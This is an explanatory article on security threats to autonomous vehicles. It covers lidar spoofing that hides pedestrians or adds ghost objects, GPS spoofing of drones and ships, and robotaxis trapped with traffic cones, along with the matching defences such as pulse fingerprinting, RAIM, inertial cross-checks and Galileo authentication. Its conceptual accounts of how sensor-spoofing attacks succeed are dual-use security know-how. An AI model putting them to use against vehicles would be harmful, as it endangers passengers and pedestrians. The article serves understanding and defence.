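where c is the speed of light and t is the time until the echo arrives. An echo after 200 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means an object about 30 metres away. By repeating the measurement in many directions, the lidar builds a point cloud, a three-dimensional map of dots in which other software looks for cars and people.

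A basic lidar measures when light arrives but cannot identify its source. Any light that arrives while the receiver is active is therefore indistinguishable from a genuine echo, according to *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues, 2026). If a pulse from another source reaches the receiver 100 nanoseconds after the lidar emits its own, the lidar can report an object 15 metres away.

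Lidar spoofing can add or remove objects. To add a convincing object, the attacker has to know where the lidar is pointing at each instant, so that the false echoes form a shape in the right place. Removing an object takes less knowledge. The attacker floods the receiver with pulses that mask the real echoes, and the dots that made up a pedestrian scatter at random.

Many newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses, which makes it virtually impossible for an attacker to place a false object by predicting when the next pulse will come. Some also use pulse fingerprinting, in which the lidar sends pulses in pairs, changes the gap within each pair, and accepts only echoes with the expected gap. Manufacturers introduced both features to stop lidars on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, and neither fully protects against a deliberate attack. A dense enough flood of false pulses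 will contain some pairs with the right gap by chance, and the lidar will accept them. A more elaborate fingerprint would need more pulses, which would either shorten the lidar's range or require more laser power, with a risk to people's eyes.

### Lidar spoofing against moving vehicles

Until recently, nearly all physical tests of lidar spoofing used stationary sensors a few metres away, and the fastest target moved at 5 km/h. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes tests on a private road in which a roadside device tracked an approaching car from about 110 metres away and kept its laser on the car's lidar as the car travelled at up to 60 km/h. A person drove the car in the fast tests. In two slower tests, the open-source driving program Autoware controlled a small experimental vehicle.

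| Attack | Lidar | Driver and speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a pedestrian | Newer model | Person, 60 km/h | Success rate of at least 96% until the car was 20 m from the pedestrian |
| Hide a pedestrian | Newer model with fingerprinting | Person, 60 km/h | 100% beyond 40 m, 50% between 20 and 30 m |
| Add a wall | Older model with a predictable scan | Person, 60 km/h | About 1,000 false points on average when the wall was 20 to 30 m ahead |
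| Hide an inflatable car | Same older model | Autoware, 5 km/h | Vehicle hit the inflatable car |
| Add a wall | Same older model | Autoware, 15 km/h | Vehicle stopped and stayed there during the attack |

Sato and colleagues take 20 metres as the braking distance at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car at that speed that first detects the pedestrian 20 metres away can hardly avoid a collision if the pedestrian is in its path. In the tests, the pedestrian stood two metres to the side.

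The 50% success rate against fingerprinting between 20 and 30 metres is weak evidence that the attack works, because the detection software found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that distance even without an attack. If an attack counts as successful whenever the software misses the pedestrian, the laser made no visible difference there. The evidence is much clearer between 50 and 70 metres, where the software found the pedestrian every time without the attack but never during it.

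No test used a self-driving vehicle at high speed. Sato and colleagues consider it very likely that the crash and the needless stop would also happen at speed, and the tracking results support this for the lidar. But the Autoware vehicle used an older sensor, the fast tests took place on a flat, straight road, and commercial robotaxis may have undisclosed countermeasures. Before publishing, the team informed companies that use lidar in their automated vehicles.

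Some vehicles also use lidar to locate themselves, by comparing each new point cloud with earlier ones or with a map. False points can then shift the vehicle's estimate of its own position. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) studied this attack on robots that follow fixed routes, such as an automated bus, and assumed that the robot located itself by lidar alone. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) made the attack work more often in cities and indoors, where many distinctive surfaces had usually protected the vehicle. It also presented a defence that uses inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own acceleration and rotation. These sensors give a second estimate of the vehicle's movement that laser light does not affect, so a conflict with the lidar estimate reveals the attack.

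### A second test for each echo

Nonaka and colleagues, at Keio University in Japan, have built a lidar chip that adds brightness to the fingerprint. For each measurement the lidar chooses at random both the gap Δt between two pulses and the ratio r of their strengths. It accepts a pair of echoes only if the measured values, Δt′ and r′, satisfy

|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε,

where τ and ε are small tolerances. Distance and dark clothing weaken both echoes by the same factor, which cancels out in the ratio, so a genuine pair still passes. A flood of foreign pulses may contain the right gap by chance but will much less often contain the right gap and the right ratio together.

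In a test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, a flooding attack defeated every measurement without the new brightness check. With the check, 73% of the point cloud survived and the pedestrian was visible again. The result is a proof of concept, because the team worked indoors, scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths, and applied the check to the recorded data afterwards. The chip has not yet run the whole process in real time. The team also tested only the basic flooding attack, and stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence.

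Software can also look for the attack after the lidar has produced its points. Sato and colleagues think the random scatter should not be hard to recognise. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), however, describes the false points as statistically indistinguishable from genuine ones in the point cloud alone. Both may be right, because it is easier to notice that a whole region has turned to noise than to tell which points in it are real. The car needs the real points to know whether a person is standing there, so *Neural Reconstruction* tries to rebuild them from the full record of the returning light.

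### Following one error through the car

A wrong distance is an output insufficiency in ISO's chain, and several programs process it before the car does anything dangerous. *SoK: How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the System Error Propagation Graph to describe this process. Its nodes are attacks, errors inside the system, and physical consequences such as a collision. Each arrow between nodes has a condition that must hold for the error to pass along it. The nodes also record how precise the error is, how continuous it is, and how close to the car it appears.

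In one worked example, the attacker fakes a vehicle that exists only in the lidar data. The attacker could cause hard braking directly by making the vehicle appear right in front of the car. But with modern sensors and good detection software, an object nearer than 5 metres is hard to fake, because a lidar gathers many points from anything close and the attacker has to imitate them all. A less direct attack starts with a fake moving vehicle at medium range.

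| Stage | Error at this stage | What lets it continue |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The lidar software reports a vehicle that isn't there | The false points recur over many scans |
| Fusion | The ghost enters the combined picture from lidar and camera | Lidar outweighs the camera |
| Tracking | The ghost acquires a history of positions and a speed | It moves consistently; the tracker can bridge short gaps |
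| Prediction | The software expects the ghost to cross the car's path | The predicted meeting point is close to the car |
| Planning | The program decides to brake hard | The braking is needed for the path it has chosen |
| Control | The brakes act | The controller carries out the plan |

Tracking and prediction normally make a car safer, but here they fill the gaps in an intermittent false signal and make the car predict an imminent collision with a distant object that doesn't exist. Every stage after the first correctly processes the data it receives.

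The graph organises expert judgement but gives no probabilities. Zhang and colleagues asked 15 specialists to check graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs right or largely right on each aspect of correctness, but only 53% were satisfied with the treatment of uncertainty.

### Why most attacks on sensors stop short of a crash

Zhang and colleagues drew eight findings from 121 papers, six of them about whether an attack is feasible on a complete vehicle. Attackers often struggle to be precise because weather, lighting and sensor noise change what they produce, and an outsider rarely knows which sensors and software a car uses. The error must also appear close enough that the car has to respond, as with the ghost vehicle.

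Many attacks also need to last, because cars smooth out brief errors. A ghost has to persist for several frames, until the car brakes, but a real object has to stay hidden for much longer. A car at 60 km/h takes three seconds to go from 70 metres to 20 metres from a pedestrian, and a laser that hides the pedestrian has to work for nearly all of that time. A false road sign is more like a ghost, since a car that remembers signs has to detect it only once.

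Real driving software differs from the chains of AI models that researchers often use in its place. For example, Baidu's Apollo may not predict the movement of an object that is barely moving. One published attack made a parked car appear to set off, but in Apollo that error would not have reached later stages of the software. Other errors cause harm only in particular scenes. A hidden stop sign matters at a junction with crossing traffic, and a delay in detection matters most when the car is quickly approaching something.

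The remaining obstacle is sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate. The survey covers 59 attacks on detection or localization, and researchers had tested only four of them against sensor fusion. So for most of the others, nobody has shown whether they would work on a car with several kinds of sensor.

The last two findings are less reassuring. Tracking and prediction can amplify an error, as with the ghost, and an error in the car's estimate of its own position spreads to every program that relies on it.

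This analysis applies well to stereo distances because a false near distance goes almost directly to the emergency brake, with little need for tracking or prediction. This helps explain why half a second was enough.

An attacker who wants to cause a collision by making an obstacle look farther away than it is has to maintain the error until the car is almost there, whereas causing a sudden stop takes only a moment of false readings. Suppose a car is travelling at 40 km/h and can slow by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs about 9 metres to stop. If it overestimates every distance by half, it will start braking when it calculates that the obstacle is 9 metres away. The true distance will be 6 metres, and the car will hit the obstacle at roughly 23 km/h. If the pattern stops working at a true distance of 10 metres, the car can still stop in time.

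### What sensor fusion stops

Fusion works best when an attack affects one kind of sensor and another has a clear view. If a laser erases a pedestrian from the lidar data, a camera may still detect them. Zhang and colleagues note that, in benchmark tests, fusion makes cars more robust against attacks on a single sensor.

How many sensors an attacker must deceive depends on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose the car has one camera and one lidar. If it brakes when either detects an obstacle, an attacker can stop it by deceiving one sensor, but has to deceive both to hide a pedestrian. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, the attacker has to deceive both to stop it, but only one to hide a pedestrian. A third sensor and a majority vote, as in the example from Werling and colleagues, would force the attacker to deceive two sensors in either case, provided the sensors differ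 enough that the same trick doesn't work on two of them.

Two sensors of the same kind often do not meet that condition. Lidars interfere with each other where their views overlap, so a car with several will probably scan most areas with only one, leaving no other lidar to check its readings. An attacker could also aim a separate device at each sensor.

Different sensors also share weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier work in which a specially shaped object deceived camera and lidar together, and an attack on lidar alone that dominated the fused result. Fusion also relies on synchronised sensor data. When Zhang and colleagues delayed the lidar stream by one second in recorded driving data, a well-known fusion program missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead. They introduced the delay themselves, and that program is particularly sensitive to late lidar data, so the experiment shows a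 possible weakness rather than a complete attack.

Sato and colleagues consider fusion far from a sufficient defence, partly because their attack worked on an actual driving program. However, that program detected obstacles with lidar, so the test is weak evidence about a car that also checks its cameras and radar. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer better support for their view in *SoK: Understanding the Fundamentals and Implications of Sensor Out-of-band Vulnerabilities*. They reviewed attacks in which sensors respond to signals outside their intended range, and concluded that neither fusion, self-correcting feedback control, nor intelligent perception can completely defend a machine.

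A car therefore also needs a response for when it knows a sensor is unreliable but doesn't know what the sensor is missing. Sato and colleagues recommend that manufacturers continuously check whether each sensor is usable, and suggest that the car slow down if one isn't, as human drivers should when they can't see well. A slower car is less likely to hit a hidden pedestrian and will do less damage if it does. But the attacker can still slow traffic to a crawl by jamming the lidar, even if the car recognises the attack at once.

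## False satellite signals sent to drones, ships and aircraft

Drones and ships usually work out their position from radio signals that satellites broadcast. The American GPS and European Galileo systems both offer open signals that anyone can receive for free. Until recently these signals carried no proof of origin, so a receiver could accept a counterfeit as real. In 2012 researchers used false GPS signals to make a hovering drone descend towards the ground, and analysts suspect that similar signals caused a 304-metre container ship to run aground in 2025.

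### How a receiver finds its position

Each satellite broadcasts the time, along with data from which a receiver can calculate where the satellite is. The receiver notes when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. Satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver's own clock is cheap and may be wrong by some amount b. An error of one microsecond adds about 300 metres to every distance. The measured distance to satellite i is therefore

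ρᵢ = dᵢ + c × b,

where dᵢ is the true distance and c is the speed of light. This leaves four unknowns, the three coordinates of the receiver and its clock error, so the receiver needs at least four satellites.

Satellite navigation signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. Scientific American's *Better Security Measures Are Needed Before Drones Roam the U.S. Airspace*, written by the researchers behind the 2012 drone test, compares them to the light of a 50-watt bulb 22,000 kilometres away. A transmitter on the ground can easily overpower them. Jamming masks the signals with noise, usually causing the receiver to lose its position, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits, so the receiver continues to report a position that looks normal.

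The format of the civil signals is public, so any manufacturer can build a receiver, but a counterfeiter can also use it to imitate the signals. The US armed forces have separate, encrypted signals. The US Department of Transportation described the danger of counterfeiting in a 2001 report. According to Scientific American, policy makers and manufacturers largely ignored the danger for a decade, perhaps because they thought an attack too unlikely.

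In ISO's terms, this is a gap in the specification, and the counterfeit signal is the triggering condition. A conventional civil receiver is required to compute a position from signals in the right format, but not to verify who sent them.

### A check designed for faulty satellites

Many receivers check their inputs. Receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM) looks for a faulty satellite by comparing more measurements than the receiver needs to calculate its position. With exactly four satellites, the equations normally have a solution that fits perfectly even if one measurement is wrong. A fifth satellite can reveal an error, and a sixth usually lets the receiver identify which measurement to discard.

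*Coordinated Position Falsification Attacks and Countermeasures for Location-Based Services* (2025) describes two main ways to check satellite measurements for consistency. The first finds the position that best fits all the measurements and examines the residuals, which are the differences between the measurements and that fit. For example, a receiver may raise an alarm if the variance of the residuals exceeds a threshold, as *Real-Time Rejection and Mitigation of Time Synchronization Attacks* (2018) explains. The second leaves out suspect satellites, computes a position from the rest, and compares the answers.

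A simplified example shows what either form can detect. Suppose a ship with a perfect clock is 1,000 metres along a straight channel, and each satellite alone gives a position along it. The ship's receiver averages the positions from five satellites and raises an alarm if any of them is more than 10 metres from the average.

| Satellite | All genuine | One faulty | Three false | All false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
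| A | 1,002 m | 1,002 m | 1,502 m | 1,502 m |
| B | 998 m | 998 m | 1,498 m | 1,498 m |
| C | 1,001 m | 1,001 m | 1,501 m | 1,501 m |
| D | 999 m | 999 m | 999 m | 1,499 m |
| E | 1,000 m | 1,050 m | 1,000 m | 1,500 m |
| Average | 1,000 m | 1,010 m | 1,300 m | 1,500 m |
| Largest difference from average | 2 m | 40 m | 301 m | 2 m |
| Alarm | No | Yes | Yes | No |

When the measurement from satellite E is wrong by 50 metres, it differs from the average by 40 metres and sets off the alarm. The other four measurements agree closely, so the receiver can drop E and keep working. When all five signals are false, the receiver places the ship half a kilometre from its true position, but the measurements agree exactly as well as the genuine ones did, so the alarm does not go off.

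The same thing happens in the full calculation. Near a rough first estimate of the position, the measurements y depend almost linearly on the unknowns x, so that y = Hx + e, where H describes the directions of the satellites and e contains the errors. The receiver chooses the solution x̂ that makes the residuals r = y − Hx̂ as small as possible. Now suppose the false signals shift the measurements by Hδ, which is what they would be if the receiver really had moved by δ. The best solution becomes x̂ + δ, and the residuals are

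(y + Hδ) − H(x̂ + δ) = y − Hx̂ = r.

The false signals shift the computed position by δ but leave the residuals unchanged. No alarm threshold can distinguish them from genuine signals, because lowering the threshold would trigger just as many alarms over genuine signals as over false ones.

RAIM works well against faults because satellites seldom fail together. Independent faults would escape it only if several satellites went wrong at once, with errors that all matched the same wrong position. An attacker who generates all the signals to match one chosen position produces this agreement automatically. The calculation for BMW's three pedestrian sensors also relied on the sensors failing independently.

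*Extending RAIM with a Gaussian Mixture of Opportunistic Information* (2024) states that the original RAIM "was not designed for securing GNSS", the general term for satellite navigation. It finds that detection is feasible if enough groups of measurements contain no false ones. In the column with three false signals, the receiver raises an alarm, but if it then trusts the largest group that agrees, it will keep the three false signals and discard the two genuine ones. Newer versions of RAIM also compare GPS with Galileo, so an attacker who counterfeits only one system may create a detectable conflict with the other.

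### The Texas drone test of 2012

On 19 June 2012, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security, a team from the University of Texas at Austin tried spoofing on a drone at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the target as a sophisticated, unmodified model of the kind police forces used, about five feet long. It was hovering at about 60 feet, some 620 metres from the transmitter.

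The false signals indicated that the drone was rising, so its autopilot steered it down towards the desert floor until a safety pilot took manual control. The autopilot worked correctly, since a drone that really had drifted upwards should have come down.

The drone also carried an altimeter and inertial sensors, and it measured its height with the altimeter instead of GPS. But its software used the vertical speed from GPS to predict each new height before correcting the prediction with the altimeter, and a false speed was enough to bring the drone down. The extra sensors did not protect the drone because the software blended their data with the GPS data even when the two conflicted.

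The University of Texas at Austin's *Todd Humphreys' Research Team Demonstrates First Successful GPS Spoofing of UAV* (2012) called this the first known unequivocal demonstration that someone could commandeer a drone by spoofing. Iran had claimed a similar feat after capturing an American military drone in December 2011, but Shepard and colleagues considered the claim highly questionable. They controlled the drone in their own demonstration only briefly. Making it crash was much easier than steering it precisely, which would have required them to know its true position to within metres at every moment and to model how its autopilot would react.

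A month later, Todd Humphreys, who led the group, told a committee of the US Congress that there was no quick, easy and cheap fix. *Taking It to the House* (Humphreys, 2012) recommended spoof-resistant navigation for non-recreational drones weighing more than 18 pounds, and a digital signature in a civil GPS signal. The drone in the test weighed about 10 pounds, so the first recommendation would not have covered it.

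### The grounding of the MSC Antonia

The container ship MSC Antonia ran aground near Jeddah on 10 May 2025 while sailing there from Sudan. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations, which relays security warnings to shipping, said several vessels in the Red Sea had reported hours of GPS interference. Schuler (2025) reports in *Pole Star Confirms GPS Interference Caused MSC ANTONIA Grounding* that two ship-tracking companies, Windward and Pole Star Global, blamed interference for the grounding. Pole Star's analyst called the interference "jamming" but described fake signals that the GPS unit accepted as genuine, which is spoofing.

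Neither company is an accident investigator. Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing* notes that MSC, the shipping company, had not publicly confirmed the cause. There is strong evidence that the ship broadcast false positions. It is plausible that these positions misled the crew and put the ship on the shoal, but establishing this would require an account of what happened on the bridge.

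The best evidence that a ship is being spoofed comes from other ships. Large vessels continually broadcast their identity, and the position given by their own satellite receiver, over the Automatic Identification System (AIS). Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) analysed these broadcasts from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025 in *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*. They looked for movements that no ship could make, such as speeds above 60 knots, positions on land, or positions more than 5 kilometres off the predicted path. They kept only the places where several ships showed such movements at the same time.

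This second step rules out a broken transponder or a crew falsifying its own position, as some tankers under sanctions appear to do. Jamming would mostly leave gaps in a ship's reports, whereas spoofing produces coherent false tracks. On 21 January 2025, more than three months before the MSC Antonia ran aground, the bulk carrier Charmous appeared to jump onto a straight line from Port Sudan. At least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement. The latitude of these false tracks matched that of the MSC Antonia's later false track to five decimal places of a degree, or about one metre.

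Raymaker and colleagues found 31 areas of persistent anomalies and strong evidence of spoofing in at least 22 of them. Outside reports or known conflicts support the finding in 13 of those 22. The data cannot show who sent the false signals or from where. The method also misses displacements of less than 5 kilometres, which may be the most dangerous to a ship near a reef because the crew is less likely to notice them.

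### Interference in the air

Before dawn on 14 May 2026, a medical flight crashed into a mountainside near Ruidoso, New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report found that military jamming had disrupted the aircraft's GPS. Nobody has suggested that the aircraft received counterfeit signals. Funk (2026), in *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed*, adds that the authorities had warned pilots to expect the jamming, and that experts thought the crew should have been able to land using ground-based navigation aids or by sight. According to Walsh (2026), in *Military GPS Jamming Under Scrutiny In Fatal New Mexico Medevac Accident*, investigators were still examining in August whether the jamming contributed to the crash, and do not expect to name a cause until 2027.

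An airliner's terrain warning system compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground, so a false position from spoofed satellite signals can trigger an urgent instruction to pull up while the aircraft is cruising at a safe height. Airline crews have reported such warnings in areas with spoofing. Crews that have heard several false warnings may be slow to obey a real one.

Interference with aircraft is common. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites 36,253 interference events that the International Civil Aviation Organization recorded between January 2023 and September 2024. It also cites a separate working group's estimate of 41,000 spoofed flights in a single month. The two figures measure different things, and neither is a count of accidents. GAO's *Aviation Cybersecurity* (2026), a report to Congress by the US federal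 audit office, found that the Federal Aviation Administration had identified spoofing and jamming as threats but had not finished assessing the risk and possible countermeasures.

### What changes when no crew is aboard

The MSC Antonia and medical flight cases show that interference reaches vehicles in ordinary service, and the Red Sea tracks suggest that it can recur in the same place for months. But people were navigating both the ship and the aircraft, so neither case shows how an autonomous vessel or aircraft would have behaved. The Texas test is better evidence about automatic control, although it involved one model of drone that is now more than a decade old.

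A crew can look out of the window, compare the radar picture with the chart, and decide that the satellite position must be wrong. Designers of an uncrewed ship would have to program it to make similar checks. Software could easily reject a position on land, as when dozens of ships off Gaza appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. A shift of a few hundred metres towards a shoal is much harder to detect, because the ship could plausibly be at every reported position. The MSC Antonia had a crew and still ran aground, possibly because of spoofing.

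Losing the signal altogether can be just as dangerous for a machine without a pilot. In May 2012 a 150-kilogram drone crashed into its control station in South Korea, killing an engineer and injuring two operators. According to Scientific American, North Korean jamming most likely set off the sequence of events, which included mistakes by the operators. Many drones are programmed to fly back to base if they lose radio contact, but they can do so only if their navigation still works.

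### Checking satellites against motion

Inertial sensors can expose a false satellite position, much as they can expose a false lidar position. For instance, the satellite position might jump by 5 kilometres while the sensors record no matching movement. *Probabilistic detection of GNSS spoofing using opportunistic information* (2023) describes earlier schemes of this kind and notes that mobile-phone and Wi-Fi networks can supply another position estimate. Those networks would be little help in mid-ocean.

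Inertial sensors drift. A constant error a in measured acceleration causes a position error of ½at² after t seconds. If a is 0.01 metres per second squared, the error is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten. Airliners carry far better sensors, which typically drift by about a nautical mile an hour. These are too heavy and expensive for a small drone.

Inertial position estimates drift, so a check that compares them with satellite positions needs a tolerance that grows with time. A false position that moves away from the true one gradually may stay within that tolerance. Most systems also use satellite positions to correct the drift, so false positions will gradually bring the inertial estimate into agreement with them. A system can guard against this by keeping a second inertial estimate that it does not correct from satellites, but that estimate is useful only until its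 own drift becomes too large.

### Signed satellite signals

Authentication closes part of the gap in the specification. Galileo's version, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational on 24 July 2025. Each satellite uses a secret key to compute short codes, adds them to its navigation message, and broadcasts the key later. The receiver stores the message and checks the codes when the key arrives. Anyone can then confirm that the message is genuine, but a forger cannot produce the codes before the key is released. The receiver needs its own roughly correct clock, or it could accept codes forged after the release.

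The European Space Agency (ESA) says many receivers need only new software to use Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), all lorries and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have a tachograph (the device that records driving times) that supports OSNMA. Romania requires authenticated positions in new patrol vessels. The centre mentions autonomous driving and drone navigation only as emerging possibilities. It also plans to authenticate the data that GPS satellites broadcast.

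OSNMA authenticates the data in the message, but a receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time. An attacker who rebroadcasts genuine signals with a delay can therefore falsify the distances while leaving every code intact. OSNMA lets a receiver recognise data that did not come from Galileo, but it does not stop anyone from transmitting counterfeits and, as the centre acknowledges, does not protect against jamming.

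A second service is meant to authenticate the ranging signal itself. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* reports that internal testing began in December 2025 and that encryption is planned for almost the whole constellation within 2026. Receivers will download additional data over the internet. In the current design, they would authenticate the signal once every 30 seconds. A drone flying at 15 metres per second travels 450 metres in that time.

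A manufacturer also has to decide what the machine should do when authentication fails. If it falls back on unsigned signals, an attacker can jam the signed ones and fake the others. Some experts suggested that Iran captured the American drone in a similar way, by jamming the encrypted military signals so that it switched to civil GPS, but this remains conjecture. If the machine rejects unsigned signals, it has to continue without satellites. Shepard and colleagues therefore wanted drones to combine spoofing detection with a way of flying without GPS. A car without a reliable position can often pull over, but a drone still has to find somewhere to land.

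## Robotaxis trapped with traffic cones

Robotaxis can usually stop where they are, and companies program them to do so when the software can't find a safe way forward. In July 2023 protesters in San Francisco exploited this by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets. In the autumn of 2026 a man in Denver boxed in cars from Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, and threw eggs at them about 30 times. Far more robotaxis have stopped when nobody was trying to stop them.

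### Why a robotaxi stops and asks for help

A human driver who finds a cone in an odd place can get out and look, or guess that someone left it there as a joke. A robotaxi's software has to either drive on or stop, and its makers have strong reasons to prefer stopping. Ziwen Wan, the first author of *Too Afraid to Drive*, told NPR in a report KQED carried that the software can make a car "behave as conservatively as possible because a safety violation would be very serious". Wan studied open-source driving software, so his comment is only indirect evidence about commercial robotaxis.

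The reasoning behind such caution is easy to put in numbers. Let p be the probability that a cone marks a real danger, H the average harm from driving into that danger, and S the cost of stopping. Stopping is the better choice when

p × H > S, or p > S ÷ H.

If H is 1,000 times S, the car should stop whenever the chance of real danger exceeds one in 1,000. Even if pranksters placed 99 of every 100 cones the car meets, the chance of real danger is one in 100, ten times the threshold, so the car should still stop. Anyone who knows this can rely on the car stopping, and a company can't remove the weakness just by noticing that most cones on a certain street are pranks. However, the calculation treats S as fixed, when it actually depends on where the car stops and probably rises when many cars stop together.

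When a robotaxi's software can't determine what to do, it can also request remote assistance from staff elsewhere. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, draws on letters from seven companies and reports that these staff generally don't steer, brake or accelerate. They answer questions or approve a proposed move, and the software continues to drive. Tesla is an exception, as its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph. Waymo told the senator that its staff had never driven a robotaxi remotely on American roads, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

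Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous advice, but federal investigators found that a Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

If the connection fails or becomes too slow, many of the cars enter a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over to the side of the road. It is less clear what a car does while it waits for an answer. Bryant Walker Smith, a researcher on automated vehicles, has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. His *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* says that if a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, it arguably belongs at level 3 of the industry's scale of automation. A level 3 system relies on a person to take over when prompted, whereas a level 4 system has to reach a safe state by itself.

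### Cones on bonnets in San Francisco

The protesters belonged to Safe Street Rebel, a group that campaigns against cars and for cycling, walking and public transport. They wanted to draw attention to a state commission's vote on whether Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, could expand their services. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the group made a video telling people to find a cone, check that the car was empty and place the cone gently on the bonnet.

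A reporter for Mission Local (2023) accompanied four people on bicycles on the night of 8 July as they stopped three robotaxis, two of them in the middle of a street. On their best night that week, the group had stopped about 10, although they sometimes caught the same car more than once. The companies' recovery teams could arrive in as little as 10 minutes.

Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the cones worked. Mission Local reported that the cars treat a cone as a sign of an emergency, but a Waymo spokesperson said this was incorrect. Neither company answered NPR's questions about it. The cone may have triggered a rule about cones or blocked a sensor's view. Either way, the protesters needed no access to the software, and lifting the cone off removed the trigger.

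The group had rules meant to keep the protest harmless. Its members avoided bus stops and junctions and tried to leave cars with passengers alone. At least once, they tried to put a cone on an occupied Waymo because its windows were dark, and the woman inside shouted at them. Cruise said the protest had little effect on its fleet but risked causing congestion. Waymo called it vandalism and said it would report interference with its cars to the police. The commission later voted 3–1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours.

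### Cones and eggs in Denver

Waymo began offering rides in Denver in September 2026. A police report describes a man who stopped in front of its vehicles and placed cones around them "to prevent the Waymo vehicle from moving". He then threw eggs, sometimes without leaving his car, and drove away. Waymo counted at least 30 such incidents, and a company investigator reported seven of them to the police, according to Slashdot's *A Man In Denver Has Been Trapping Waymos* (2026), which quotes a newspaper report.

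His car would also have blocked a human driver, at least from the front, but a human driver could have got out and moved the cones.

Waymo had to take the cars out of service temporarily and spent about $2,000 on cleaning, but reported no permanent damage. If that sum covers all 30 episodes, the average was roughly $67 each, not counting lost fares. A spokesperson said that vandalism of any kind was unacceptable and that Waymo would support whatever steps the police thought appropriate.

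The district attorney's office declined to bring charges. "Because there was no damage, we don't believe that a crime was committed," its spokesman said, as quoted in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026). The office was still collecting evidence of possible damage and planned to ask the City Attorney how to stop the behaviour. The police had pictures of the man and had traced his car to a company that leases vehicles to drivers for the ride-hailing firm Lyft, but they had not identified him. They were unsure whether they could charge him with anything, and officials were still investigating on 3 December, according to *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf).

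Vandalism law works less well against trapping a robotaxi with a traffic cone when the cone leaves no scratch, because prosecutors have no repair bill to show a court, however long the car stands in the road. By contrast, San Francisco prosecutors cited damage in 2025 when they charged a man with four counts of vandalising Waymo cars (SF District Attorney, *Man Charged in Connection With Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles*, 2025). Three counts were for damage above $400, and the fourth was for damage below $400 by someone with earlier vandalism convictions. The charges came under California's ordinary vandalism law, which applies to any property.

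Other laws may fill that gap. A reader of Mission Local's report on the 2023 protest listed sections of California's Vehicle Code on tampering with vehicles and malicious mischief, but the police had not told the newspaper whether they considered coning a crime. The protesters weren't sure either, and spoke to NPR only on condition of anonymity. California has since adopted rules that let police cite the companies that operate driverless cars, but those rules do not punish people who interfere with the cars.

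### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. According to the county transport authority (SFCTA) in its account of a March 2026 public hearing, more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and emergency crews moved at least two of the cars.

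Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but may occasionally send a request for remote staff to confirm the choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time many requests arrived at once, the staff fell behind, and some cars waited in streets that were already congested. Waymo also says its cars successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. If that count is comparable with the count of stalled cars, one car stalled for every five successful crossings.

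Waymo has about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one person for every 43 cars, which may be plenty on an ordinary day. A simple model shows how suddenly it can become too few. Suppose all 70 people serve a fleet of 1,500 cars and each request takes one minute. They can then answer 70 requests a minute. If a car drives for T minutes between requests, at most 70 × T cars are on the move, another 70 are getting an answer, and the rest are waiting:

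cars waiting = 1,500 − 70 × (T + 1), or none if this is negative.

| Driving time between requests | Cars waiting | Wait for an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0 | None |
| 20 minutes | 30 | Under half a minute |
| 10 minutes | 730 | About 10 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1,080 | About 15 minutes |

Increasing requests for help from one an hour to one every 20 minutes makes almost no difference, but at one every 10 minutes, nearly half the fleet is stopped. The driving times and the one-minute response time are invented, because every company refused to tell Senator Markey how often its cars need help. The model also underestimates how many Waymo cars would be stopped, since some of the 70 remote workers would have been busy with other cities.

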